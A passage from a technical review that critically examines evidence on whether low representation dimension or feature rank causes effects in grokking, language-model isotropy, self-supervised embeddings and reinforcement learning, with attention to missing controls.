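| Transformer, addition | 66.4 ± 12.0 | 33.0 ± 2.5 |
| Transformer, division | 89.4 ± 27.3 | 48.7 ± 8.8 |
| Transformer, combining permutations | 72.6 ± 33.0 | 48.9 ± 9.1 |

The penalty itself made the feed-forward network grok addition sooner. When Kazanskii switched it on at step 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000, the networks grokked on average 4,000 to 13,000 steps after the switch, while unpenalised networks took hundreds of thousands of steps.

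The table gives the best of many settings, though, and Kazanskii chose those settings by the same measure the table reports. For permutations, sweeps with a weaker penalty and ten seeds per setting gave averages between 149 and 274 thousand steps, a much smaller improvement on 300 thousand.

### Whether the lower dimension was responsible

The penalty changed the feed-forward network's geometry. Effective dimension dropped sharply when the penalty began, then partly recovered. Networks with higher targets kept a higher effective dimension in their deepest layer.

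But the target made little difference to the speed of learning. Networks learned addition in an average of 7.0, 8.0, 14.5 and 7.0 thousand steps with targets of 16, 32, 48 and 64, and in 15 to 18 thousand with targets of 2, 4 and 8. Kazanskii concludes that compressing to eight dimensions or fewer slows learning. A few slow runs account for much of that difference, since the standard deviations at the low targets are about as large as the averages or larger. In a separate set of five runs, a target of 8 took 6.7 thousand steps, slightly less than a target of 16. If effective dimension controlled the speed of grokking, we would expect networks that differ in it to grok at different times. The results fit better with an effect shared by every version of the penalty, or with a threshold above all the targets.

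The unpenalised networks also count against a simple causal story. The effective dimension of their deepest layer had halved by about step 19,000, but the four that grokked took 283 thousand steps on average. Kazanskii treats this order of events as support, because a cause has to come before its effect. A delay of 264 thousand steps shows that halving the dimension is far from sufficient. (Dimension fell sharply again close to the transition.)

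Ordinary weight decay achieved much of the same speed-up. Raising it from the baseline's 0.1 to 1.0, with no penalty on geometry, brought the average down to 27.2 thousand steps, with a standard deviation of 43.9 thousand over five runs. Given that average and spread, one run must have taken more than 80 thousand steps, and the other four can have averaged at most 13 thousand. So in most runs strong weight decay was nearly as fast as the dimension penalty, although it was less reliable. Combining the two brought no further gain, as we would expect if they worked in the same way.

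One such route is the size of the activations. Kazanskii didn't test a sham penalty. The obvious one would penalise total variance, which amounts to setting the target to zero. It would pull every activation vector towards the mean in proportion to its distance from it, shrinking the whole cloud without directly changing its effective dimension. A target of 2 out of 128 directions comes close to this sham, unless those two directions hold most of the variance, and it still made grokking about 20 times faster.

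Layer normalisation limits this side effect in the feed-forward network but doesn't remove it. It rescales each example's activations to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so a vector of 128 activations always has a squared length of 128. The average squared length over examples equals the total variance plus the squared length of the mean vector, so the total variance can fall only if the examples move towards a shared point. However, layer normalisation usually then multiplies each activation by a learned factor. Halving all those factors would cut the penalty to a quarter and leave effective dimension unchanged.

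The transformer can shrink the penalised activations even more freely, because it normalises the input to each step rather than the output that Kazanskii penalised. The next normalisation then restores their size. This might partly explain why the penalty helped transformers less, though Kazanskii suggests that they already grok faster without it and so have less room to improve.

The benefit also disappeared in wider transformers. With 32 activations per position, a penalty with a target of 4 halved the time to learn addition. With 64, only two of five penalised networks grokked within the training budget, and with 128 only one did. Every unpenalised network of those widths grokked. Kazanskii didn't retune the penalty for each width, so a higher target might have worked.

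### A control for low rank

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, ran the kind of control that the dimension penalty lacks, but for weight matrices. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. From the start of training, they wrote one matrix W as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. This limits the rank of W to at most r, so W can use at most r directions.

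Writing a matrix as a product also changes how gradient descent updates it, whatever the value of r. The right comparison is therefore a network that uses the same product but with r large enough to impose no limit. The table shows how many of five runs grokked (reached 95% test accuracy) and how many steps those runs took.

| Limit on rank | First matrix of the feed-forward step | Embedding matrix |
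|---|---|---|
| Product with no limit | 5 of 5, 14,100 steps | 5 of 5, 18,050 steps |
| 32 | 5 of 5, 14,350 | 1 of 5, 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5, 16,312 | 4 of 5, 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5, 16,417 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 1 of 5, 12,500 | 0 of 5 |

An ordinary transformer took 10,500 steps. The limits of 16 and above leave enough room for the final solution, which needs only about 13 directions of the first matrix and 8 of the embedding. Imposing low rank in advance still didn't help and often prevented grokking.

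In a feed-forward network, limiting the rank of the first weight matrix slowed grokking relative to a control that wrote the matrix as a product with no limit on rank. The control grokked in 1,667 steps, compared with 12,483 for the original network. Limiting the rank to 64 raised the time to 2,450 steps, and limiting it to 32 raised it to 4,133. The limited networks still grokked three to five times faster than the original, but the control shows that this speedup came from writing the matrix as a product, not from low rank.

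Mehendale and Chopra also penalised the nuclear norm of the first matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. By step 11,500, the penalty had lowered the matrix's effective rank (an entropy-based measure computed from singular values) from 115.9 to 78.5, and it delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. In unrestricted transformers, effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after grokking began, whether grokking began at step 6,500 or step 21,000. They conclude that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause.

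These experiments don't directly refute Kazanskii's, because they act on weights and start at step zero, whereas Kazanskii waited until the network had fitted its training data. The embedding limit is the closest to a test on activations, since a low-rank embedding matrix also limits its output vectors to a few directions, and it was the more harmful of the two. Low dimension therefore doesn't speed up grokking in general, but a late penalty on the activations of later layers might. Comparing that penalty with one on total variance would help settle the question.

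Training a network towards low rank helps when the correct answer is a low-rank matrix. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that, in such problems, penalising squared weights alone does not induce grokking, but a nuclear-norm penalty does, preferably at the smallest strength that works and with training that continues well past overfitting.

Even for a single task, modular addition, the best dimension of this kind depends on the architecture and the loss. Mehendale and Chopra counted the directions a trained network uses by deleting the weakest directions of a weight matrix until the outputs changed by more than 10%. The transformer needed 8 to 13 directions per matrix. It represented numbers with waves around the circle of 97 values, using about four frequencies with two directions each. A feed-forward network trained on the same task with squared error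 spread its solution over most of the 48 possible frequencies and needed 122 to 127 of its 128 directions.

### Raising and lowering isotropy during fine-tuning

Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned three language models, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks with the loss

cross-entropy + λ · (1 − IsoScore\*)

A positive λ rewards isotropy and a negative λ rewards anisotropy. IsoScore\* is effective dimension rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so for these models' 768-dimensional activations, a change of 0.01 in the score corresponds to about 7.7 effective dimensions.

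They tried six values of λ, three of each sign, and a negative value worked best for every model and task. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were mostly small. Of the 27 combinations of model and task, 21 improved, one stayed the same and five got worse, with a median change of +0.3 points. Eleven of the gains and one of the losses are more than twice their standard error. These examples show the range, with standard deviations over five seeds:

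| Model and task | No penalty | Lower isotropy |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, whether one sentence follows from another | 56.8 ± 0.7 | 58.1 ± 1.0 |
| BERT, finding the answer to a question in a passage | 87.0 ± 0.1 | 87.8 ± 0.1 |
| BERT, five grades of sentiment | 50.0 ± 0.3 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |
| ALBERT, two grades of sentiment | 93.1 ± 0.2 | 93.1 ± 0.3 |
| DistilBERT, whether a sentence answers a question | 87.4 ± 0.3 | 86.3 ± 0.3 |

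Rudman and Eickhoff picked the best of 24 penalty settings for each combination (six values of λ and four ways of blending the covariance estimates), but ordinary fine-tuning had no equivalent settings to choose from. That selection alone could produce gains of a few tenths of a point, even if isotropy had no effect. The stronger evidence that the sign of λ matters is that the best value was negative all 27 times, which the selection wouldn't explain.

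However, a positive λ can raise the isotropy score much more than a negative λ can lower it, because these models are highly anisotropic to begin with. A positive λ may do harm by forcing large changes within a few epochs of fine-tuning, while a negative λ changes little. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that fine-tuning may not reveal whether isotropy is harmful in itself.

Accuracy also depends on how the penalty estimates isotropy. Estimating it from each small batch alone, without blending in a covariance matrix from a larger sample, lowered accuracy on the sentence-inference task by 3.9 points in ALBERT, 6.2 in BERT and 0.8 in DistilBERT, compared with the best blend. The losses in ALBERT and BERT are larger than any gain from lowering isotropy.

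Rudman and Eickhoff also estimated intrinsic dimension, which rose and fell with isotropy. But the penalty mainly changed the early layers, and the later ones stayed anisotropic even when λ was positive. The conflict between isotropy and clustering is therefore a less convincing explanation, because the tight clusters that help a classifier should matter most in the last layer. The penalty also pools activations from all layers into one cloud, so the score can fall because one layer's activations grow, even if no layer changes shape.

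Seven of the nine tasks have two to five classes, and we would expect an accurate classifier on those tasks to have a low effective dimension because of neural collapse. The experiment suggests that lowering the dimension slightly below the level reached by ordinary fine-tuning is harmless and sometimes useful.

### Why the cosine penalty missed isotropy

Earlier attempts to make language models more isotropic penalised the average cosine similarity between activation vectors. If x̂₁, …, x̂_M are the M vectors in a batch, each scaled to length 1, and m is their average, the penalty works out as

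(1/M²) · Σ x̂ᵢ·x̂ⱼ = ‖m‖² − 1/M

where the sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j. The penalty therefore depends only on how far the average direction is from zero. If half the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and half are (−1, 0, 0), then m is zero and the penalty is as low as it can be, although the cloud lies on a single line.

As this formula predicts, Rudman and Eickhoff found that the cosine penalty moved the mean of the activations, mostly along one coordinate, but that the last layer's isotropy scores after training were only 0.004 to 0.007, or about four to six effective dimensions out of 768. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, had already found that the cosine penalty changed neither the isotropy of a translation model's output weights nor its translation quality.

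Ding and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushes the singular values of the output weights towards a chosen, slowly falling curve. This made the weights almost perfectly isotropic, but it lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. The curve sets both the size and the evenness of the singular values, so the penalty also changed the scale of the pretrained output weights. In some language-understanding tasks, the penalised models gave the same answer to every question, which looks more like a training failure than harm from isotropy.

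### Isotropy in continued pretraining

Fine-tuning tasks with only a few classes are an unusual test because a language model normally has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) applied both penalties while continuing to pretrain nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on text in ten African languages. They trained a separate model for each language.

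Observational evidence gave good reason to try a training penalty on isotropy. Across 30 languages, final-layer activations tended to be more isotropic for languages with more available text. The rank correlation was positive in all nine models and ranged from 0.25 to 0.88.

Each penalty changed the property it targeted and hardly affected the other property. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, the isotropy penalty raised the isotropy score by 0.027, or about 110 effective dimensions. The model averaged 24.8% on inference, knowledge and mathematics questions with the penalty and 25.0% with ordinary continued pretraining. The isotropy penalty changed this average by at most 0.2 percentage points in every model. Meyer and Buys also tried negative values of λ while tuning and found no benefit, so Rudman and Eickhoff's result didn't hold in their experiments.

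The cosine penalty did slightly better in most of the larger models. It raised a model's average score by at most 0.4 points, in Gemma 3 4B, and lowered Gemma 3 1B's by 0.2. Meyer and Buys infer that separating individual vectors matters more than using the whole space evenly. Differences this small only weakly support this, and judging from its formula, the cosine penalty seems to have mainly re-centred the activations.

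The null result for isotropy is informative in models like Llama 3.1 8B, where the penalty changed isotropy substantially. It is less informative in Qwen3 8B, where the isotropy score rose by only 0.001, and in the smallest models, which were close to guessing on most questions. The penalty also acted only on the final layer, where the readout can largely compensate for a change in the spectrum. Training language models from scratch at several levels of isotropy would be a more decisive test. Current evidence is consistent with a wide range of values for the best final-layer dimension for predicting text.

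### Collapse without labels

A self-supervised network learns from unlabelled data, often by comparing two views of the same image, such as two random crops. It learns to give both views similar activation vectors, called embeddings, or to predict one embedding from the other. Researchers then freeze the network and train a readout on a labelled task.

A network trained only to make its embeddings of different views of an image agree can reach zero loss by giving every image the same embedding. Training with labels prevents this, because a readout can't separate classes that share one embedding. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all embeddings are nearly identical, from dimensional collapse, where they fill only a few of the available directions. Both differ from neural collapse, which keeps the classes apart.

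Complete collapse makes an accurate readout impossible, so at least some spread is necessary here. This does not determine how much spread is needed or how even it should be.

VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun published in 2022, adds two penalties to the agreement term. One penalises any embedding coordinate whose standard deviation falls below a threshold. The other penalises the squared covariance between different coordinates. If both penalties reach zero, every coordinate varies and no two are correlated, so the embeddings vary in every direction. The variances can still differ, because the threshold is only a minimum.

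*LeJEPA* goes further and pushes embeddings toward an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same variance in every direction. Its penalty projects a batch of embeddings onto many random directions and tests whether each set of projected values looks like a standard bell curve. If the projections match in every direction, the cloud must be an isotropic Gaussian.

### The argument for an isotropic target

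Balestriero and LeCun reason that the designer of a general-purpose network doesn't know which tasks it will be used for, and so shouldn't favour any direction in advance. They support this with two results about linear readouts, comparing embeddings with the same total variance.

The first concerns a readout trained with a penalty on its squared weights. If the penalty has strength 1 (in units of variance per example), the readout recovers a share μ/(μ + 1) of any signal along a direction with variance μ. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it recovers 80% of a signal along the first direction and 50% along either of the others. With variances of 2, 2 and 2, it recovers 67% along every direction. Even variances are therefore better for a task that depends on the second direction and worse for one that depends on the first. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for any uneven set of variances, the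 even set has less bias on some task.

Their other result concerns a readout without a weight penalty. Random errors in the labels make its weights uncertain, in proportion to the sum of 1/μ over the directions. That sum is 2.25 for variances of 4, 1 and 1, and 1.5 for variances of 2, 2 and 2, which is the minimum for that total. Stretching the representation to even out the variances therefore makes the weights more stable, but it doesn't change the predictions, because without a penalty the readout compensates exactly for any stretch.

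The case for isotropy with linear readouts therefore depends on the first result, which concerns the worst possible task. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, make this objection and add that natural tasks have structure that uneven embeddings can exploit. Balestriero and LeCun also analyse readouts based on nearby points, and find that the isotropic Gaussian uniquely minimises a measure of their bias at a fixed total variance. This is a stronger argument for isotropy, because such readouts can't undo a stretch of the embedding space.

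### LeJEPA without isotropy

Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA reaches 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear readout on a large frozen network. This accuracy can't be credited to isotropy, because Das and Chaudhari found that the embeddings weren't isotropic. The embeddings' effective dimension stayed far below the number of coordinates throughout training.

The penalty often fails to detect unused dimensions. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates, confined them to a smaller subspace, and adjusted them to minimize the penalty. All the batches that filled only 48 dimensions passed the penalty's test, as did 90% of those that filled only 32.

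Adding more random directions didn't help because of sampling error. If the embeddings fill r of d dimensions evenly, the variance measured along a random direction has its own variance across directions, equal to 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). For r = 48 and d = 64, this is about 0.010. With a batch of 256, sampling error alone produces a variance of about 2/256, or 0.008, even when the underlying distribution is isotropic. A larger batch reduces the sampling error, and with 1,024 embeddings the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

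Das and Chaudhari then enforced the target more strictly. An isotropic Gaussian has three properties: its vectors point in all directions equally often, their lengths follow a known distribution, and length is independent of direction. They wrote a penalty for each property and compared the versions on 100 ImageNet classes, averaging over three seeds:

| Penalty | Accuracy of a linear readout |
|---|---|
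| Original LeJEPA penalty | 78.9% |
| Directions, lengths and independence | 80.0% |
| Directions and lengths only | 81.0% |

Enforcing the target more strictly raised accuracy, and so did dropping the independence condition. Das and Chaudhari attribute the second gain to removing a conflict between that condition and the agreement term. When two views of an ambiguous image point in different directions, the network can reduce the disagreement by shortening both vectors. Images that lie between two classes therefore get short vectors. This makes length depend on direction, which the independence condition discourages.

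This is evidence that an exactly isotropic Gaussian is too strict a target. It is not evidence that fewer dimensions are better, because the most accurate version still spreads directions evenly over the whole space. The penalties compared also differ in how easy they are to optimise. Das and Chaudhari report that the original LeJEPA's accuracy varies by up to 7.7 points with the strength of its penalty, several times the differences in the table.

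### Relaxing the target for planning

In *Sub-JEPA*, Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026) relaxed the isotropic target in world models, which are networks that predict the results of actions. An encoder turns each camera image into an embedding with 192 coordinates, and a predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and the action. A planner uses these predictions to choose actions. Their baseline, LeWorldModel, applies the LeJEPA penalty to all 192 coordinates together.

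Sub-JEPA instead projects the embeddings into K fixed, randomly chosen subspaces of 192/K dimensions each and applies the penalty within each one. The embeddings must then look isotropic within each subspace, but different subspaces can contain the same values. In the extreme case with K = 32, the same six numbers could appear in every subspace, satisfying the penalty with only six independent directions. Complete collapse would still violate the penalty, because the values in each subspace have to vary.

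The table shows the percentage of planning tasks solved, with standard deviations over six seeds.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sub-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 84.3 ± 4.2 | 95.0 ± 2.8 |
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 82.7 ± 4.4 | 84.0 ± 4.0 |
| Pushing a block | 84.7 ± 6.5 | 89.0 ± 5.3 |
| Handling a cube in 3D | 67.3 ± 5.0 | 76.3 ± 6.0 |

Only the gains on the two-room and cube tasks are more than twice their standard error. Sub-JEPA also lowered the effective rank (an entropy-based count of dimensions, computed from variances) most on those two tasks. Zhao, Nie and colleagues conclude that the full penalty forces the embeddings into more dimensions than the tasks need. That is plausible, since a position in the two-room task takes only two coordinates, but a pattern across four tasks is weak evidence.

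Varying the number of subspaces, K, gives a better test for the two-room task. With K = 1, which is nearly the same as the baseline, the success rate was 87.0%. It rose fairly steadily to 95.0% at K = 32, then fell to 92.0% at K = 64. The cube task shows no such trend. Its success rate stayed between 68% and 70% up to K = 16 and was 67.7% at K = 64, so the isolated peak of 76.3% at K = 32 could be partly luck.

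Relaxing the penalty too far hurt performance on block pushing, where success fell from 89.0% with 16 subspaces to 28.0% with 32 and 9.0% with 64. Zhao, Nie and colleagues suggest that six dimensions are too few for a reliable test of normality. But six-dimensional subspaces worked well for the other three tasks, so something about block pushing must also matter. The task may need more independent directions than the relaxed penalty guarantees.

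The gains probably don't come from extra information in the embeddings. In block pushing, linear readouts recovered the positions of the agent and the block slightly better from Sub-JEPA's embeddings than from the baseline's, but recovered the block's angle slightly worse. Geometry can affect planning even when the information is unchanged, because these planners usually choose the actions whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's. Irrelevant variation in the embeddings adds to every distance, and such a planner has no readout weights to compensate for it.

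Changing other features of the penalty affected planning more than relaxing it did. When the researchers replaced the orthogonal projections with matrices of random numbers, success fell to 53% in the two-room task and 13% in block pushing. The rows of the random matrices are about 14 times as long as those of the orthogonal projections, so the penalty favours embeddings about one-fourteenth the size. The replacement therefore changes the embeddings' size as well as their geometry.

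The researchers could test whether lower dimension helps by keeping the full isotropic penalty and reducing the number of coordinates from 192 to roughly the effective rank that Sub-JEPA reached. If this produced the same gains, the number of dimensions would be a good explanation. Otherwise, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as allowing variances to differ or making the penalty easier to satisfy during training.

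LeJEPA and Sub-JEPA disagree partly because they serve different purposes. An image encoder for unknown tasks benefits from keeping many directions, since a later readout might need any of them. A world model for one environment has to represent a known and often small set of quantities, and extra directions may only add noise to the distances the planner uses.

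## Feature rank in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions. Its performance is its return, the total reward it collects. During training, the rank of its last hidden layer sometimes falls sharply, and returns often fall too. Since 2020, researchers have been testing whether the fall in rank causes the fall in returns.

### Learning from predictions

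An agent playing a video game observes the current state (the screen), chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward. Many agents choose by estimating each action's value, which is the expected total reward after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. A neural network computes this estimate as Q(s, a) = w_a · φ(s), where φ(s) is the last hidden layer's activation vector for state s and w_a is the readout's weight vector for action a.

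The agent could learn these values by waiting for the game to end and adding up the rewards. Temporal-difference learning instead uses the network's own estimate for the next state. The training target is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best next action has an estimated value of 10, the target is 10.9. Learning from one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping.

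The targets therefore change whenever the network's estimates change. An agent that learns while playing (online) also changes its own data, because a better player reaches different states. An agent that learns from a fixed record of past play (offline) has changing targets but fixed data. Both kinds of agent need a network that can keep fitting new targets, an ability researchers call plasticity.

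### A penalty against rank collapse

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that bootstrapping lowers feature rank and that low rank then prevents the network from fitting its next targets. They measured effective rank as the number of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 99% of the sum of all of them. They trained DQN, a standard agent that learns action values, on recorded Atari games. Its last hidden layer had 512 activations but often ended with an effective rank of 20 to 100, and returns generally fell as rank fell.

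"Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives good evidence that bootstrapping lowers feature rank. Rank still collapsed when the network was reinitialized before each round of fitting, and when it was trained to estimate the values of a fixed policy. Rank didn't collapse when the targets were the actual total rewards instead of bootstrapped estimates.

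The effect is easiest to see in a network that repeatedly fits its own outputs, with no new rewards. If each round preserves 90% of one component of the outputs and 50% of another, ten rounds leave 35% of the first and 0.1% of the second. In practice, rewards partly restore the weaker components.

To test whether preventing the collapse improves returns, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

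0.001 · (σ_max² − σ_min²)

Here σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the activations in a batch. The researchers tested it on DQN, CQL (a method for learning from fixed datasets) and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN.

| Agent | Data | Games improved | Median change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Fixed record | 16 of 16 | +74.5% |
| CQL | Fixed record | 11 of 16 | +14.1% |
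| Rainbow | Collected while playing | 12 of 16 | +20.66% |
| DQN | Collected while playing | – | −11.5% |

If the penalty had no effect, Rainbow would still improve in at least 12 of 16 games about 4% of the time. The offline DQN result is much harder to attribute to chance.

The penalty generally raised rank, but it can also shrink the activations. As with Kazanskii's penalty on grokking networks, halving every activation cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the rank. Smaller activations might help by keeping value estimates from growing far too large, which can happen when an agent learns from its own predictions. The experiments lack a sham penalty that shrinks the activations equally without evening out their singular values. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty "only addresses a symptom" and not the root cause.

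### Rank when rewards are rare

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity more directly. They took copies of agents from different stages of training, trained each copy to reproduce the outputs of a random network, and recorded the error after 50,000 steps. In most games, copies from later stages had modestly higher error.

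Lyle and colleagues also measured feature rank, this time as the number of singular values above a fixed cut-off. In games where Rainbow falls short of human players, agents with low rank scored less than half the human average, while those with high rank tended to do better. In one run on a version of Pong with rarer rewards, the agent made progress only after its rank had recovered. They conclude that a high enough rank appears necessary for progress but doesn't guarantee it.

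However, a lack of rewards could explain both low rank and low scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that an agent may never find one. Its score is then low, and so is its feature rank, because its network can fit every target by outputting zero for all states, without distinguishing between them.

Their intervention, InFeR, gives better evidence. It adds ten extra outputs to the network and penalises their squared distance from 100 times their initial values, which tends to keep feature rank high. With InFeR, both Rainbow and a variant of DQN improved greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, where the DQN variant had found no reward without it. Across 57 games, the gains came mainly in those where Rainbow was far below human level. Progress slowed in some other games, such as Asteroids.

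InFeR also restrains how the earlier layers change. To find out which effect mattered, Lyle and colleagues gave the readout extra inputs from a random network, which added directions without restraining the layers, but this didn't help. In the games where InFeR had hurt performance, doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or reversed the harm, which suggests that the restraint had left the network too little capacity to learn. They conclude that InFeR works by regularising learning throughout the network. They didn't test a penalty that restrains the earlier layers equally but lets rank fall, so the benefit may not depend on rank.

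### Raising rank without raising returns

*An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested the hypothesis on a much wider range of agents. Higher rank correlated with higher returns across a narrow range of training settings, but the correlation disappeared across a broader range. The correlation in language models similarly shrank after controlling for training settings.

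Several changes raised rank without improving returns:

- Replacing ReLU with tanh, which squeezes its input to between −1 and 1, raised the final rank by about 67.
- A strong auxiliary loss, which trained the network to recognise altered versions of the same screen, prevented rank collapse but lowered returns.
- The optimiser RMSProp tended to give higher rank than Adam, but lower returns.

DQN also earned higher returns than networks trained to imitate the recorded player, despite having a much lower rank.

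Higher rank is therefore not enough to improve returns. It might still help, because each change had other effects that could have cancelled a benefit. Tanh alters the gradients throughout the network, and a strong auxiliary loss competes with the main task. The experiments lack a control that changes rank while keeping the activation function, the optimiser and the strength of any auxiliary loss the same.

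The study also identifies a likely common cause of low rank and low returns. High learning rates left many ReLU neurons dead, meaning they always output zero. If η of a layer's D neurons are dead, its rank can't exceed D − η. Dead neurons also pass no gradient back to earlier layers, so they could hinder learning even if rank itself had no effect. Rank correlated strongly with returns in ReLU networks, but not in tanh networks.

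Gulcehre and colleagues also estimated an "average treatment effect" by comparing agents above and below a given rank. In the game Gravitar, ReLU agents above the median rank scored 1.15 higher on a normalised scale than those below it, while for tanh agents the difference was 0.19. Gulcehre and colleagues did not assign these ranks, though, and they note that the estimate need not be causal.

Whether low rank accompanies poor performance also depends on timing. Rank often fell to single digits within the first few updates, as the agent learned simple behaviour, and then recovered without loss of performance. A second collapse late in training often coincided with falling returns. Performance was poor only when rank was severely low.

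### Collapse in a policy-gradient method

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla and colleagues studied PPO, which trains two networks. The actor outputs the probability of each action, and the critic estimates values. PPO collects a batch of play and trains on it several times before collecting another. To avoid drastic changes, it stops encouraging an action once the action's probability has changed by more than a set ratio since the batch was collected.

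Training for more passes over each batch made the actor's feature rank fall sooner. In the Atari game Phoenix, the actor's rank and returns eventually collapsed together, while the critic's rank was still high. By then, nearly every neuron in the actor's last hidden layer was dead, so the actor chose actions with the same probabilities in every state.

Low rank can also undermine PPO's limit on how much the policy changes. If the activation vectors for two states point in the same direction, an update that makes an action more likely in the first state also makes it more likely in the second. Once the second state reaches the limit, PPO discards further updates from that state, but updates from the first can still push the second past the limit.

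To counter the collapse, Moalla and colleagues penalised the squared change in the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons since the agent collected the batch. In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, rank rose and returns no longer collapsed. But the network also had fewer dead neurons, smaller inputs to its neurons, and a better ability to fit new targets, and any of these, rather than the higher rank, could explain the improvement in returns. A useful control would be a penalty that slows learning by the same amount without preserving rank.

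In another experiment, the actor and critic shared all their hidden layers. In the same two games, this lowered the highest ranks, raised the lowest ones and improved returns, so moderately low rank is compatible with better returns. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, rank and returns both collapsed. Hiding 90% of the rewards in Phoenix made sharing harmful there too. Moalla and colleagues restrict their causal claim mainly to the period around collapse, which in the Atari games meant single-digit ranks.

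### Growing value estimates

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, compared low rank and runaway value estimates as possible causes of failure. They trained agents to control simulated bodies in 612 runs, using wide networks without normalisation and often many updates per step. In the HalfCheetah task, returns kept rising even though rank fell and more than three quarters of the neurons in the critic's last hidden layer became dormant (almost inactive).

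In two other tasks, Walker2d and Ant, some runs diverged, meaning the critic's loss exploded. The table shows how well measurements at step 15,000 predicted which runs would diverge by step 80,000. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Measurement | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant neurons | 0.38 | 0.37 |

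Falling rank predicted divergence about as well as growing values did, so predictive accuracy doesn't show which of them, if either, causes it. Timing offers a little more evidence. In 24 diverging runs measured more often, values began to rise unusually fast before the divergence. In 14 of those runs, rank also departed from its earlier trend, typically 500 steps after the values did.

Growing values can lower the measured rank directly. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) describes how networks trained on targets with a large average tend to store that average in their weights, which makes some singular values grow very large. Suppose a layer has 100 singular values of 1, so that Kumar and colleagues' count is 99. If one grows to 10,000 and the others stay the same, the count falls to 1, and the entropy-based rank that Bu and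 colleagues use falls from 100 to about 1.1. The readout may still be able to use the other 99 directions, which are as large as before.

This makes the missing control on Kumar and colleagues' penalty more important, because the penalty pushes down the largest singular value and so might have improved returns by restraining value growth.

However, value growth doesn't explain everything. Periodically resetting the critic in HalfCheetah gave higher returns in all six paired runs, so the collapse may have lowered returns even though the agents didn't fail, but a reset changes much more than rank. In Walker2d, 17 of 32 runs diverged without layer normalisation and none of 32 diverged with it, but adding it lowered the median return.

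Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity as the share of its error on new targets that a network could remove in a fixed number of steps. They trained agents on three control tasks with added noise. Periodic resets helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the noise in the agents' observations increased. In the most difficult conditions, the main failure was unstable value estimates, not a gradual loss of plasticity.

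*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms for plasticity loss and proposes a remedy that keeps gradients at a suitable size. The remedy improved performance, but the improvement isn't evidence that rank matters, because it came from acting on the gradients.

### Extreme collapse and moderate differences

The case that low rank does harm is strongest when almost no directions remain. If every neuron in the last hidden layer is dead, φ(s) is zero for every state and the agent can't respond to what it observes. If only one direction remains, every action's value depends on a single number, so the agent can't distinguish states that share that number. No readout can compensate for this, so returns will be lower unless the task is very simple.

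There is no comparable argument for a difference between, say, 100 and 120 directions. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) trained walking controllers for three simulated robots. Networks with normalisation and connections that skip layers had ranks 17 to 24 higher than plain networks, but earned similar returns. The robots they controlled also moved more smoothly, although the architecture could have caused both the smoothness and the higher rank.

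Some evidence does link high rank to better returns. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DQN learning a simplified version of Breakout started with an effective rank of about 107 out of 128 and took 40 million steps to approach 119. A new training method reached a high rank much earlier, and its advantage in returns was largest during the same period. According to the paper, these experiments "cannot establish causality" because the method also changed how the network learned.

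The HalfCheetah critics fall between these cases. Bu and colleagues call a set of runs collapsed if rank typically ends below 60% of its peak and more than half the neurons are dormant. A layer with 2,048 neurons can meet both conditions and still have many directions left, so the fact that these agents still work doesn't contradict the evidence of harm at single-digit ranks.

The original hypothesis therefore holds up best as a claim about minimum rank. An agent needs enough feature directions to distinguish the states that matter, but there is no consistent evidence that adding more improves returns. Even near the minimum, the effects of low rank are hard to separate from those of dead neurons, and Klein and colleagues describe the causal relationship between the two as unclear. They class rank collapse as an internal symptom of plasticity loss rather than a cause.

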